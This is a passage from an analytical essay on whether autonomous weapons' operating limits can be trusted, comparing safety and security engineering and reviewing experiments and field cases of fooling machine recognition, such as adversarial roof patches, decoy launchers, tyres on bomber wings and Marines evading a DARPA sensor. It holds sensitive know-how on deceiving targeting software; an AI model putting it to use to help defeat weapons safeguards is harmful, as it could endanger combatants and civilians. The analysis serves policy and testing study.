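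These arguments are persuasive about war in general, but they do not show that every military task lacks data. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves recommend judging AI task by task, and in their 2020 essay they accept automation where people can precisely define the conditions for each action in advance. Those conditions are easier to define for shooting down a missile heading for a ship than for hunting fighters in a town. A navy can also collect data by flying target drones at its own defences as often as its budget allows and recording the results.

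Holland Michel's point about failures is harder to answer, because more data of the same kind would not remove failures that nobody can anticipate. Limits could still restrict the consequences of those failures. For example, engineers may know how far a gun's shells can travel even if they cannot foresee how its software will fail.

### Envelopes that engineers have modelled wrongly

A weapon leaves its operating envelope when a listed condition is no longer met. Suppose engineers approve a weapon for dry desert with visibility of at least two kilometres, and a sandstorm cuts visibility to 200 metres. A suitable sensor can detect the change, and the weapon can stop attacking until the air clears.

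An operating envelope is wrongly modelled if every listed condition holds and the weapon still does not work as expected. Suppose a weapon identifies armoured vehicles by their heat pattern and passed its tests in winter. On a summer afternoon, the sun heats parked fuel tankers until they produce a similar pattern. The listed conditions, including dry ground and good visibility, are all met. The engineers did not list the temperature of sunlit metal because it made no difference in winter. The weapon may keep striking tankers until someone notices the mistake, revises the list and tests the weapon again.

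Leahy and colleagues call for methods that can tell these two situations apart. They trace the problem to "unknown unknowns". Engineers usually verify a machine against a model of its surroundings, and they cannot model what they do not know about. The danger is greatest when the machine operates somewhere its designers did not intend, when its surroundings change, or when the machine itself changes them. Weapons change their surroundings more than most machines do. After the first strike, the next target may appear among smoke, fires and hot wreckage that were not there when the attack began.

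The first premise is persuasive in large part because the operating envelope may be modelled wrongly. Even a very long list of conditions may leave out the one that matters. Car developers have the same problem, but they can discover missing conditions over millions of kilometres of ordinary driving. A missile may spend ten years in storage and then be used in combat for a few weeks, which gives its developers much less opportunity to discover what they missed.

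### Permitting a few cases and excluding the rest

Defenders of operating limits can reply that a limit could permit a few cases that engineers understand well and exclude everything else, without describing every situation that might arise in war.

Whether a specification works in this way depends on how engineers treat the conditions it leaves out. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a car may drive on every type of road if its specification does not cover road types. Engineers can make stricter assumptions, and for a weapon the safer convention is to forbid any condition the specification does not cover.

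Excluding conditions greatly reduces the number of combinations that engineers must test. The ten attributes with four values each produce 1,048,576 combinations. If the specification permits only one value for eight of the attributes and two values for each of the other two, four combinations remain. Engineers can test those four thoroughly, and they do not need to know how well the weapon would perform in the others because it is not allowed to strike in them. However, a weapon with such strict limits will often be unavailable when a commander wants it.

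This reply has two gaps. First, a written exclusion works only if someone or something detects the excluded case. A rule against striking when civilians are present does not protect a family that neither the weapon nor its operator has seen. Second, a list can restrict only the attributes it includes. The engineers in the desert example could have ruled out use on hot afternoons only if they had thought of them.

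Engineers can narrow the second gap by choosing surroundings where little can interfere with the weapon. A fence keeps out shepherds, cattle and delivery vans, whether or not the engineers anticipated them. Engineers can also limit the space the weapon has to account for. Wiesbrock finds a railway easier to describe than a road because the critical region is the clear strip around the track. A gun that responds only to fast objects approaching its own ship has a similar advantage because it can ignore most of what happens in the surrounding sea and sky.

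The choice of target also helps make an autonomous weapon predictable, but other factors matter too. The ICRC says that a weapon's performance depends on a target profile that picks out military objectives, the accuracy of its sensor, the reliability of whatever triggers the strike and the accuracy of the strike. Weather, terrain and damage can affect the sensor, trigger and strike differently.

### Sea, air and land compared

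How well exclusion works in a particular place depends largely on clutter (anything that hides or resembles a target), the presence of civilians, communications with an operator, and how distinctive the targets are.

Conditions on the open sea seem relatively easy to specify in advance, although civilian ships complicate the task. There is little clutter apart from waves, which can hide small boats from radar in rough weather. Operators can usually reach a weapon by satellite unless the enemy jams the link. Warships are military by nature, and many can be identified by their radar emissions. But a warship with its radar off may be hard to tell from a merchant ship of similar size, and merchant and fishing vessels cross most seas.

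The proportion of merchant ships can matter more than how empty the sea is. Suppose a weapon recognises 95 per cent of warships and mistakes 1 per cent of merchant ships for warships. Among ten warships and ten merchant ships, it will on average match 9.5 warships and 0.1 merchant ships, so about 1 per cent of its matches are wrong. Among one warship and 100 merchant ships, it will on average match 0.95 warships and one merchant ship, so more than half of its matches are wrong. If the enemy fleet stays in port, every match is wrong, even though the software is the same and the water is just as open.

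There are even fewer civilians under water, and nearly all large submarines are military. But sonar still picks up considerable clutter, because sound bends as temperature and salinity change, and it echoes off wrecks and the seabed. A sonar profile may also fail to distinguish an enemy submarine from a neutral one of the same class. Radio and satellite navigation signals barely penetrate seawater, so the limits have to be right before the weapon dives, since an operator usually cannot correct a mistake afterward.

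In air defence, conditions depend heavily on range. Few civilian objects resemble a missile flying fast and low towards a warship, and the operator is on board, so supervision does not depend on a radio link that an enemy could cut. Waves and clouds of metal chaff still create radar clutter, though, and a human may have only seconds to intervene. At longer range, airliners and friendly aircraft share the sky with the targets, and small military drones can resemble birds or civilian drones. Neither air nor sea is safe by default. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

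Deserts offer long lines of sight and little vegetation, but dust can obscure everything. Around dawn and dusk, vehicles and the ground may reach similar temperatures, which makes infrared images harder to read. Open ground suits both radio communication and jamming. A tank is distinctive there, but a fighter's pickup truck may be identical to a herder's. There may be very few civilians for a hundred kilometres and then a convoy of them on the only road, which the army also uses.

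Overhead sensors work poorly in forests. Leaves and branches hide parts of vehicles, so a weapon has to identify a target from the parts that remain visible, and a summer test may be a poor guide to performance after the leaves have fallen. Trees also weaken radio signals and interfere with satellite navigation. A forest may hold few civilians in peacetime, but people who flee a bombed town often hide in the woods, under the same cover as the soldiers.

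Cities are the hardest places to specify in advance by nearly every measure. Civilians are everywhere, vehicles and buildings change use, and walls block radio and reflect satellite signals, which can shift a weapon's calculated position. Bombardment also alters the streets, so last week's map may be wrong. A list of the objects in a city that might match a vehicle profile would have to include much of its traffic.

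Yet a target can be distinctive even in a city. An active protection system, mounted on an armoured vehicle, detects an incoming rocket or missile and destroys or deflects it just before impact. It needs to recognise only fast objects heading for the vehicle, and very few civilian objects fit that description. But fragments from the interception may hit people standing nearby, so the system's operating limits have to cover who is close to the vehicle as well as what is flying towards it.

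### What armed forces do at present

Current practice mostly follows this logic of exclusion. Armed forces have used close-in weapon systems and active protection systems for several years, and the ICRC sees their supervised use as evidence that militaries already impose limits to help them comply with the law, although it does not think the limits work equally well everywhere. It gives no failure rates, so its account shows that armed forces find these limits usable, but not how often the weapons strike the wrong target.

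Landmines show that a limit that is easy to state can still be a poor one. A pressure mine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, which is one of the simplest specifications of any autonomous weapon. Engineers can test that condition very accurately, but a farmer can set off the mine just as a soldier can. The ICRC says that armed forces have used mines much less restrictively than other autonomous weapons, and that the unacceptable humanitarian consequences led to treaties prohibiting or restricting mines.

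The first premise is therefore too strong as a claim about all autonomous weapons. For a gun that defends a ship against missiles at short range, people can state most of the conditions that matter, and have done so for years. The premise is far more plausible for a weapon that searches a town for vehicles, where engineers would have to list too many things they cannot measure or have not thought of. For a loitering munition that hunts radars in a desert or at sea, whether the conditions can be specified depends largely on how well its users know what else is there.

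## Accidental failures and failures caused by an opponent

The second premise of the sceptical argument is that tests cannot represent combat conditions, because the opponent influences which conditions the weapon meets. This premise depends on the difference between safety engineering and security engineering. Safety engineers estimate how often things go wrong by chance, through wear, bad weather or human error, while security engineers assume that someone is looking for the worst case and will deliberately cause it.

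### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), explain the difference using cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that let computers check each other's identity or approve a payment. A protocol may contain only two to five messages, so it looks easy to get right. But it has to work over a network that an opponent may control, and that can give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They call this network Satan's computer. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explains that Murphy's computer, by contrast, makes only random errors.

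In one of their cases, a large British bank needed its cash machines to keep working overnight while its mainframes were busy. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip but did not link the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine wrote someone else's account number on his own card and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. A random fault would hardly ever replace one valid account number with another and leave everything else intact, so the flaw could go unnoticed through years of ordinary use. The criminal taught the trick to others, and the bank eventually had to move to fully online processing.

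*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) describes the difference more generally. Engineers in every field promise that a system will do its job if its surroundings satisfy certain assumptions. An operating envelope is such a promise, and its listed conditions are the assumptions. In security engineering, the surroundings include someone trying to make the assumptions false.

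*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) applies the same contrast to weapons. Everyone who works at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, but a weapon is built for use against an enemy, who will try to make it fail.

Chance failures still matter in war. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. But with 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, the batteries had millions of opportunities to make such a mistake. Scharre concludes that even a very low probability of failure per opportunity can produce an unacceptable number of accidents.

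Chance failures are also hard to detect in weapons that use machine learning. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers may keep adjusting a weapon until it passes its tests in temperate Europe. The weapon may then perform worse in the tropics, even if its training data included tropical scenes. Testers could find that fault by sampling more places, but this is much less effective for finding failures caused by an opponent.

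### Average loss and largest loss

The two disciplines measure risk differently. Let *c* stand for a combination of conditions, p(*c*) for how often the weapon meets it, and L(*c*) for the expected loss when it does. A safety engineer takes the average over all the combinations:

average loss = Σ p(*c*) × L(*c*)

A security engineer takes the maximum over the set A of combinations that the opponent can bring about:

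largest loss = max L(*c*), for *c* in A

The second formula does not include the frequencies p(*c*). A rare combination adds little to the average, but its rarity does not protect against failure if the opponent can create it at will.

Suppose an operating envelope contains 1,000 equally common combinations of conditions, and the weapon always fails in two of them. Under randomly chosen conditions, it fails 0.2 per cent of the time. Testers who do not know about the two combinations run 1,500 trials under randomly chosen conditions and see no failures. At 95 per cent confidence, they can conclude only that the failure rate is at most about 0.2 per cent, or roughly three divided by the number of trials. That is the weapon's actual rate, so they cannot rule out the two combinations.

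A weapon with both faults would pass all 1,500 trials about one time in twenty (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With only one faulty combination, it would pass more than one time in five. An opponent who can create even one faulty combination causes a failure every time. The largest loss is then 1, which is 500 times the average loss, although the weapon and its test record are the same.

Random trials are also an inefficient way to look for such faults. In 1,500 random draws, some of the 1,000 combinations come up several times and about 223 never come up. Testers who tried each combination once would find both faults in at most 1,000 trials, but they would need a complete list, and an opponent may create a combination that is not on it.

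### Attempts to join the two disciplines

Safety and security engineers use similar diagrams but calculate probabilities from them differently. A *fault tree* works back from a disaster to the faults that could cause it, and an *attack tree* works back to the steps an attacker could take to cause it. When either of two events is enough to cause the disaster, a fault-tree analyst adds their probabilities and subtracts the probability that both occur, while an attack-tree analyst takes the higher probability, because the attacker will choose the more promising method (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, 2021).

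With independent probabilities of 10 and 20 per cent, the fault tree gives 28 per cent and the attack tree gives 20 per cent. These results don't show that attackers are less dangerous than accidents, because 20 per cent in the fault tree is the chance that a fault will occur, while in the attack tree it is the chance that an attack will work once someone tries it. Engineers who put both kinds of probability into one tree have to decide what the result means.

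Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 methods for analysing safety and security together. They found that these methods mostly combine older tools and add nothing designed to analyse how safety and security interact, an interaction they call "still ill-understood". Their running example is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. Weapons can present the same conflict. A munition that does not strike when its camera image looks odd is less likely to hit the wrong vehicle, but an enemy can stop it from striking by making vehicles look odd.

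Some later work adds defences to the diagrams. Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, analysed a cloud service that communicates with satellites. They listed 22 faults, attacks or combinations of them that could stop it from working reliably, and found no effective defence against six. The list is useful for deciding what to fix, but they had no probabilities to put into the tree, so it does not show how likely the service is to fail.

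Other engineers prefer to keep the two analyses separate and exchange results. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper about the Chinese word that covers both safety and security, describes a framework by Johnson and Kelly that works this way. It also cites guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, is incomplete if it leaves out security. The U.S. Department of Defense also requires both for autonomous weapons, with a military standard for system safety and a separate instruction for cybersecurity.

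The British guidance implies that showing that operating limits make a weapon predictable requires both a failure rate from random trials and an account of what an opponent could do to the weapon within those limits. Much of the public evidence on what an opponent could do comes from experiments on image recognition.

### Experiments on deceiving image recognition

An *adversarial patch* is a printed pattern that a computer has optimised to make recognition software fail. Someone could try to hide a vehicle from a drone by putting one on the vehicle's roof.

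Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches against YOLOv3, a detector from 2018 that they had trained to find vehicles from above. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. They first pasted the patches into photographs digitally and measured mean average precision, a standard accuracy score with a maximum of 100 per cent. Some of their results allow a direct comparison of accidents with attacks:

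| What changed in the photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| Simulated weather, such as rain, fog or snow | 34% |
| A random patch on the roof | 20% |
| An optimised patch on the roof | 6% |

The optimised patch did far more damage than the weather, but a random patch did most of the damage that the optimised one did. This suggests that an unskilled attacker with a sheet of patterned paper could do much of what an expert can.

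The outdoor results are harder to interpret. The researchers put roof patches, which were sheets of coated paper measuring 1,189 by 841 millimetres, on three vehicles and filmed them from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. With patches on or around the vehicles, the detector's average confidence that it was seeing an object fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its usual level. Patches laid around a vehicle reduced confidence the most in the digital test but were less effective than roof patches outdoors, probably because small errors of placement and angle matter more for patches on the ground.

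Woo and Lee do not report how many vehicles the detector missed outdoors, and a detector can lose confidence and still find the vehicle. They cite a 2022 study by Du and colleagues for the outdoor figures, so those measurements may be older.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found much weaker effects under stricter conditions. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to learn which colours their printer could reproduce, then had a computer design decals using only those colours. The decals also had to fit on one flat panel of a vehicle and could not rely on detail too fine for an aerial camera to see. In their images, a decal two metres wide is only about 36 pixels wide.

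Shrestha and colleagues had full access to one object detector and one segmentation model, which labels each pixel of an image. They then tested the decals in simulation on 13 set-ups, most of which they had not used in the design. They compared each result with the result for a control decal of the same size, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of the vehicle. The pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the failure rate of any object detector, but it had a larger effect on some segmentation models.

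The printed decals had no detectable effect when photographed outdoors. However, the sample could rule out only success rates above 13.3 per cent, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent. The outdoor test has the same weakness as the 1,500 clean trials, since it cannot distinguish decals that never work from decals that work about one time in eight.

Shrestha and colleagues review earlier outdoor tests, whose results also conflict. Du and colleagues found that patches on and near cars still worked outdoors. But Hartnett and colleagues concluded that such attacks are substantially harder than previous work suggested, and den Hollander and colleagues found that patches become less effective with distance.

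The recent experiments therefore show that deliberate deception can badly impair an old detector in edited photographs, but they do not settle how well such deception works from the air. Neither team tested a weapon's own software, and a printed pattern designed for an ordinary camera may not affect an infrared or radar sensor. Both teams tried to hide vehicles and did not measure how easily an opponent could make a weapon mistake a bus for a tank. That mistake matters more under the law of war than overlooking a tank, which is a failure for the weapon's user.

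### Opponents with limited means, knowledge and time

The largest loss is a pessimistic measure, because it assumes that the opponent can create the worst combination in A every time. Defenders of operating limits can reply that real opponents have limited means, knowledge and time. If the opponent in the 1,000-combination example creates a faulty combination in a share *q* of encounters and leaves the rest to chance, the failure rate is:

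*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.002

An opponent who succeeds one time in ten raises the failure rate from 0.2 per cent to about 10.2 per cent. One who succeeds only once in 500 encounters still doubles the original rate. Limits on the opponent's means therefore make failure much less likely than in the worst case, but they have to be severe before the original test result is a good guide again.

Restricting what an opponent can make does not always weaken the attack. Shrestha and colleagues compared decals in their printer's real colours with decals designed from an idealised, evenly spaced set of colours. The decals in printable colours were more effective against three of six segmentation models of one type, but less effective against two of the four detectors.

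Lack of knowledge is a more serious obstacle. An opponent who does not know which two of the 1,000 combinations are faulty, and tries them one at a time in random order, will need about 334 attempts on average to find one. If each attempt puts a real vehicle at risk, few armies could keep searching that long. But an opponent who has captured the weapon, or can obtain similar software, may be able to run most of the search on a computer.

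Once someone has found a fault, others do not have to repeat the search. The criminals who used the bank's cash machines needed only one person to discover that the PIN was not linked to the account number.

The Pentagon directive makes A smaller by including only realistic and practicable countermeasures, but this works only if testers judge correctly what is practicable. Almost anyone can put a sheet of paper on a car roof, for example. The directive separately requires armed services to design AI in these weapons to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing.

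People can easily underestimate how much control an opponent could realistically have. Satellite television pirates had almost complete control of the network, which Anderson and Needham admit "may seem a bit extreme" as an assumption about an opponent. The pirates replaced a chip in the decoder or placed a computer between the decoder and the subscriber's card. In one case, their chip blocked the message that would have disabled the card of a customer who had stopped paying. Such attacks cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds.

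### Adversarial testing

Testers can also imitate the opponent. In adversarial testing, a team searches for conditions that make the system fail, instead of sampling conditions in proportion to how often they occur. In the 1,000-combination example, such a team would go beyond the 1,500 random trials by testing the combinations not yet covered, looking for signs of weakness, and concentrating on conditions similar to those that nearly caused a failure.

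This narrows the gap between the average and the largest loss. If the team finds a combination that causes failure, the largest loss is at least as large as the loss from that failure, but finding none doesn't rule out such a fault, because the team may not have looked in the right place.

The history of cryptographic protocols suggests how much such a search can miss. In 1978, Needham and a colleague published a protocol in which two people exchange three messages to prove their identities to each other. In 1989, Needham and two other researchers published a formal logic for checking protocols and used it to show that an attacker could reuse old messages against this one. In 1995, Gavin Lowe found a different flaw. Someone in contact with one of the two people can relay messages between them and impersonate the first person to the second. Anderson and Needham compare this to playing postal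 chess against two grandmasters and relaying each one's moves to the other.

The protocol was public and only three messages long, and experts had examined it for weaknesses, but they missed this flaw for 17 years. A disastrous flaw in another published protocol went unnoticed for 12 years. A weapon's recognition software is vastly more complicated, and far fewer people can inspect it. But there is no sign that criminals found these flaws before the experts did, which supports the view that opponents' knowledge is limited too.

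Anderson and Needham still think systematic checking is worthwhile. They report that formal methods uncovered many flaws, and that much of the benefit came from making people write down exactly what a protocol should do. They mainly recommend that designers state their starting assumptions and goals explicitly. For an autonomous weapon, this would mean stating which enemy actions the operating envelope allows for, as well as which weather and terrain. Adversarial testers could then attack those assumptions one by one, and a commander would know which enemy tricks the testers had not tried.

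### Guarantees against every change of a bounded size

Some methods for verifying machine-learning software give mathematical guarantees, which do not depend on testers guessing what an opponent will do. For a particular image *x*, a guarantee of this kind states that the software *f* will give the same answer for every altered image *x′* that is close enough to *x*:

f(*x′*) = f(*x*) whenever ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε

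The expression ‖*x′* − *x*‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest change the guarantee covers. Within that bound, the guarantee holds however clever the opponent is, because it covers even the worst change.

This directly answers the second premise, but the usual bound does not cover the changes opponents make. Suppose the guarantee covers changes of up to two brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel. An opponent with a two-metre decal can change about 1,300 pixels from nearly black to nearly white. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) notes that object detectors already resist tiny pixel changes better than classifiers do, and that other attacks alter a patch or the whole surface of a vehicle. A guarantee against tiny changes therefore mainly protects the weapon against attacks it already resists fairly well.

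Other guarantees instead limit the area of the change, and cover anything an opponent might put inside a patch of a certain size. These are closer to the real problem, but the opponent can respond with a larger patch or a tarpaulin. People often notice large patches because of their high contrast, but nobody may be looking at the image before an autonomous weapon strikes. Even a perfect guarantee of this kind shows only that the software's answer will not change, so software that already mistakes a lorry for a tank will continue to do so.

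Guarantees are most useful when they rest on a physical limit that the opponent cannot exceed. Suppose a ship's gun fires only at objects approaching faster than 150 metres per second. No enemy can make a fishing boat or a lorry move that fast, so testers do not have to predict every trick that might make one look like a missile. The gun would need a further rule for aircraft, which can fly that fast, and its designers would have to show that false radar signals could not make a slow object seem fast. If they can show this, the second premise is false for that gun where boats and lorries are concerned, because the limit holds under any conditions the opponent chooses. A weapon that recognises vehicles by their appearance lacks this protection, since paint, netting and plywood can change a vehicle's appearance in almost any way.

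## Opponents who know a weapon's limits, and whether to publish them

An enemy who knows that a ship's gun fires only at objects faster than 150 metres per second can attack the ship with slow drones. Even a well-chosen limit can help an opponent who knows it, so armed forces have to decide how much to reveal about their weapons' limits.

### Three ways to exploit a limit

*Avoidance* means operating where or when the weapon may not strike. The slow drones are one example, and an army that moves only by day to escape a weapon restricted to night use is another. Avoidance usually has a drawback for the enemy. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft carried the Shrike, an early anti-radiation missile, and North Vietnamese crews learned to switch off their radars when they suspected one was coming, so that the missile had nothing to home in on. But a battery with its radar off could not guide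 its own missiles at the aircraft, so the Americans still achieved much of what they wanted.

An *induced abort* happens when the enemy imitates a condition in which the weapon must not strike, so that the weapon breaks off its attack. If a weapon must hold fire near civilians, soldiers may try to make a military convoy resemble a civilian one. The law of war forbids some of these tricks, such as feigning civilian status to kill an opponent, but designers cannot count on the enemy to obey the law.

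*Deception within limits* means creating conditions that the limits permit but in which the weapon makes a mistake. For example, the weapon may strike a decoy or miss a soldier even though the place, hour and weather are all within its limits. If two of 1,000 permitted combinations of conditions cause mistakes, an opponent who creates either one is using deception within limits.

Only deception that works within a weapon's limits bears directly on whether those limits are illusory. A weapon that does nothing because the enemy has avoided it or made it abort is behaving as its limits lead the user to expect, even if the user loses the battle. Such aborts can still undermine a limit indirectly, because commanders who keep losing strikes to them may loosen it.

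### Robotaxis and traffic cones

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis with traffic cones. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes how members of a group called Safe Street Rebel ran into the road, set a cone on a car's bonnet, checked that nobody was inside and cycled away. The car flashed its lights and stayed where it was. The group did this dozens of times within a few months to protest against companies using the city as a testing ground.

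Cruise and Waymo did not answer questions about why a cone could disable their cars. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told KQED that developers make driving software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be very serious. A car may therefore refuse to drive normally even when it is safe to do so. This explanation is plausible but not established, because Wan had studied open-source data rather than the two companies' software.

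Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the activists' pranks had little impact on its fleet, and the available figures support this. Mission Local followed the activists on a night when they took up to 45 minutes to stop one car from each company. The companies' teams could arrive within about ten minutes, although a technician then had to reset the car, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*. Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at a time and Cruise about 300 at night. If both cars were back in service after ten minutes, the fleets lost about 0.1 per cent of their running time over those 45 minutes.

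An autonomous weapon would be more vulnerable to this kind of trick than the car was, because no technician would go into enemy territory to undo it and an army can send out more people than the activists could. The activists also needed no inside knowledge. They used a cheap cone and could see at once from the car's reaction whether the trick had worked.

The cars were cautious about cones but not about every hazard. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars interfered with rescue operations, for instance by driving through emergency tape or over fire hoses. A *conservative limit*, one that engineers set well inside the tested conditions, leaves a margin only for the hazards it covers, so the same machine can stop too readily for some objects and still fail to stop for others.

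### Marines, wooden launchers and tyres

The best-known military case comes from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. The U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. The system was part of Squad X, a programme that DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes as a way to make AI a true partner for infantry. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to supply it with data. On the seventh, the engineers challenged eight Marines to touch the sensor undetected.

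All eight Marines approached the sensor undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a stripped fir tree that he was carrying. They deceived the system within its operating limits, since it was built to detect people approaching the sensor. The engineers had trained it to recognise people walking, and it failed to recognise the Marines when they moved differently or hid themselves.

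Eight successes in eight attempts would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 69 per cent if the attempts were independent, but some Marines worked in pairs. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not indicate what AI could do by 2023, and detection software has improved a great deal since. He still concluded from it that there will always be unusual cases and that opponents will keep looking for them. Phil Root, the DARPA official who described the test to Scharre, said that people are especially difficult targets. A tank looks like a tank even when moving, whereas a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon. The Marines' success is therefore weaker evidence against a weapon that targets only tanks.

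Decoys in Ukraine have had more serious results. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden replicas of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones had spotted the replicas and relayed their positions to ships in the Black Sea. People helped choose these targets, so the replicas did not defeat an autonomous weapon, but software that identified launchers by their shape from above would have to tell the same replicas from real ones.

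Images from 2023 showed bombers on Russian airfields with car tyres laid across their wings, a countermeasure that seems to have been aimed at machines. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. It is not publicly known whether the tyres saved any bombers.

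Layton's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021), a study for the Australian Defence College, argues that AI's main use in combat in the short to medium term will be to "find and fool". Machine learning picks out objects against a cluttered background faster and better than people do, but an opponent can fool it. If Layton is right, armies will routinely develop tricks against each other's recognition software, and testers should treat such tricks as normal conditions of use.

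### The abort dilemma

A weapon's limits protect people better if it aborts more readily, but this also makes the weapon easier for an enemy to disable.

Suppose a loitering munition breaks off whenever its software detects signs of civilians, and engineers can choose between a cautious and a bold setting. The cautious setting recognises civilians 98 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there are none. The bold setting recognises them 70 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. The enemy then learns to imitate signs of civilians, and the imitation works 90 per cent of the time against the cautious setting and 20 per cent against the bold one. In 100 missions, ten of them with civilians present, the average results are:

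| Setting | Strikes despite civilians (10 missions) | Strikes with no civilians and no imitation (90 missions) | Strikes with no civilians but with imitation (90 missions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.2 | 85.5 | 9 |
| Bold | 3 | 89.1 | 72 |

On a test range, where nobody imitates civilians, the cautious setting prevents nearly all strikes near civilians and gives up fewer than four legitimate strikes. When the enemy imitates civilians, it gives up 63. A commander who switches to the bold setting recovers those strikes, but also strikes 15 times as often when civilians are present. The imitation therefore endangers civilians through the commander's reaction to it.

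Better sensors would ease the dilemma if they could detect imitations, but they would not help if the enemy used real civilians.

The consequences of an abort also depend on the weapon's task. If a loitering munition breaks off, its user loses a munition and an opportunity, but if a ship's defensive gun holds fire, the crew may die. Commanders can therefore be more cautious in attack than in defence. Fortunately, the guns for which false aborts are most dangerous mostly engage targets that few civilian objects resemble.

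If a munition turns away from a convoy because its software cannot rule out a school bus, the abort can be a humanitarian success even though the enemy may get through. Testers need to count both completed missions and unintended strikes, because the first measure alone would treat the abort as a failure and the second would miss the military loss. The humanitarian benefit may also be temporary, since the commander might then shell the convoy with a weapon that has no such safeguard.

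Limits that protect civilians can also encourage an enemy to shelter among them. Any army that obeys the law faces this problem, even though Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians as shields, but a fixed rule makes the shelter more reliable. A human commander may lawfully attack a gun beside an occupied house if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, so the gun's crew can never be sure they are safe. If an autonomous weapon may not strike near civilians at all, a crew who know the rule can be sure they are safe from that weapon. The attacker can still use other weapons, so the crew gain only limited protection by moving next to the house.

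The same problem would arise under treaty rules, which are public. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to restrict lethal autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature and to ban those that target people. It illustrates the first rule with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The rule would protect the later passengers, but soldiers would also learn from it that they are safe from autonomous weapons whenever they travel by bus.

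### The case for disclosure

Some people need to know a weapon's limits for their own safety. A merchant captain can avoid an area where autonomous weapons are active only if someone has announced it, and a farmer can return to a field with confidence only after knowing when weapons there can no longer strike. If the area and duration are kept secret, such people can find out only by accident.

Allies have a similar interest in knowing a weapon's limits. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado whose two crew members died. An allied air force that knows how a battery classifies aircraft can check whether its own might be mistaken for targets. An army that borrows or buys a weapon needs to know its limits to use it properly.

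Disclosure also lets outside engineers look for faults that the developer missed. After a wrongful strike, it helps investigators decide who was responsible, because without published limits an army can describe almost any strike as a reasonable mistake. If the weapon struck outside its published area, investigators can ask whether the unit set it up wrongly or the weapon malfunctioned. If it struck a civilian lorry inside the area, they can ask whether the evidence for the limits was good enough.

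Disclosure is less effective at building trust between states. A government might try to reassure its neighbour by announcing that the weapons along their border cannot strike beyond a certain line, but the neighbour cannot inspect the software, and an engineer could change it overnight. Satellite images let foreign officials count missile launchers but do not show what a weapon's software allows. The announcement is still useful if the neighbour could see a strike beyond the line, which would show that the promise was false.

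### The case for secrecy

To deceive a weapon that is operating within its limits, an enemy must know when it makes mistakes, and the weapon's user needs the same knowledge. Scharre argues that control over an autonomous system depends partly on the operator's ability to predict its behaviour, including the conditions in which it will fail. A manual that lists those conditions helps a commander avoid them but would also help an enemy create them, and a better manual would help both more.

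Losing such a manual is more serious for autonomous weapons than for human sentries because many weapons share the same software. A trick that deceives one sentry may not deceive the next, but Scharre warns that if all weapons of one type have the same fault, large numbers could fail at the same time.

Keeping a weapon's precise limits secret can also make an enemy waste effort. Soldiers who do not know that a weapon operates only at night have to hide from it by day as well. If they do not know where it operates, they may take a long detour around a place where it could not have struck them.

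These arguments do not apply equally to every kind of information. A list of conditions in which the software confuses lorries with tanks would help an enemy deceive the weapon, but a statement that the weapon attacks only warships would be of little use to an enemy navy, which cannot fight without warships.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers settled a similar question long ago. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not need to be secret and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Under this rule, now called *Kerckhoffs's principle*, the only secret should be the key, a piece of information that users can easily change. Modern ciphers follow the principle, and the designs of the most widely used ones are public.

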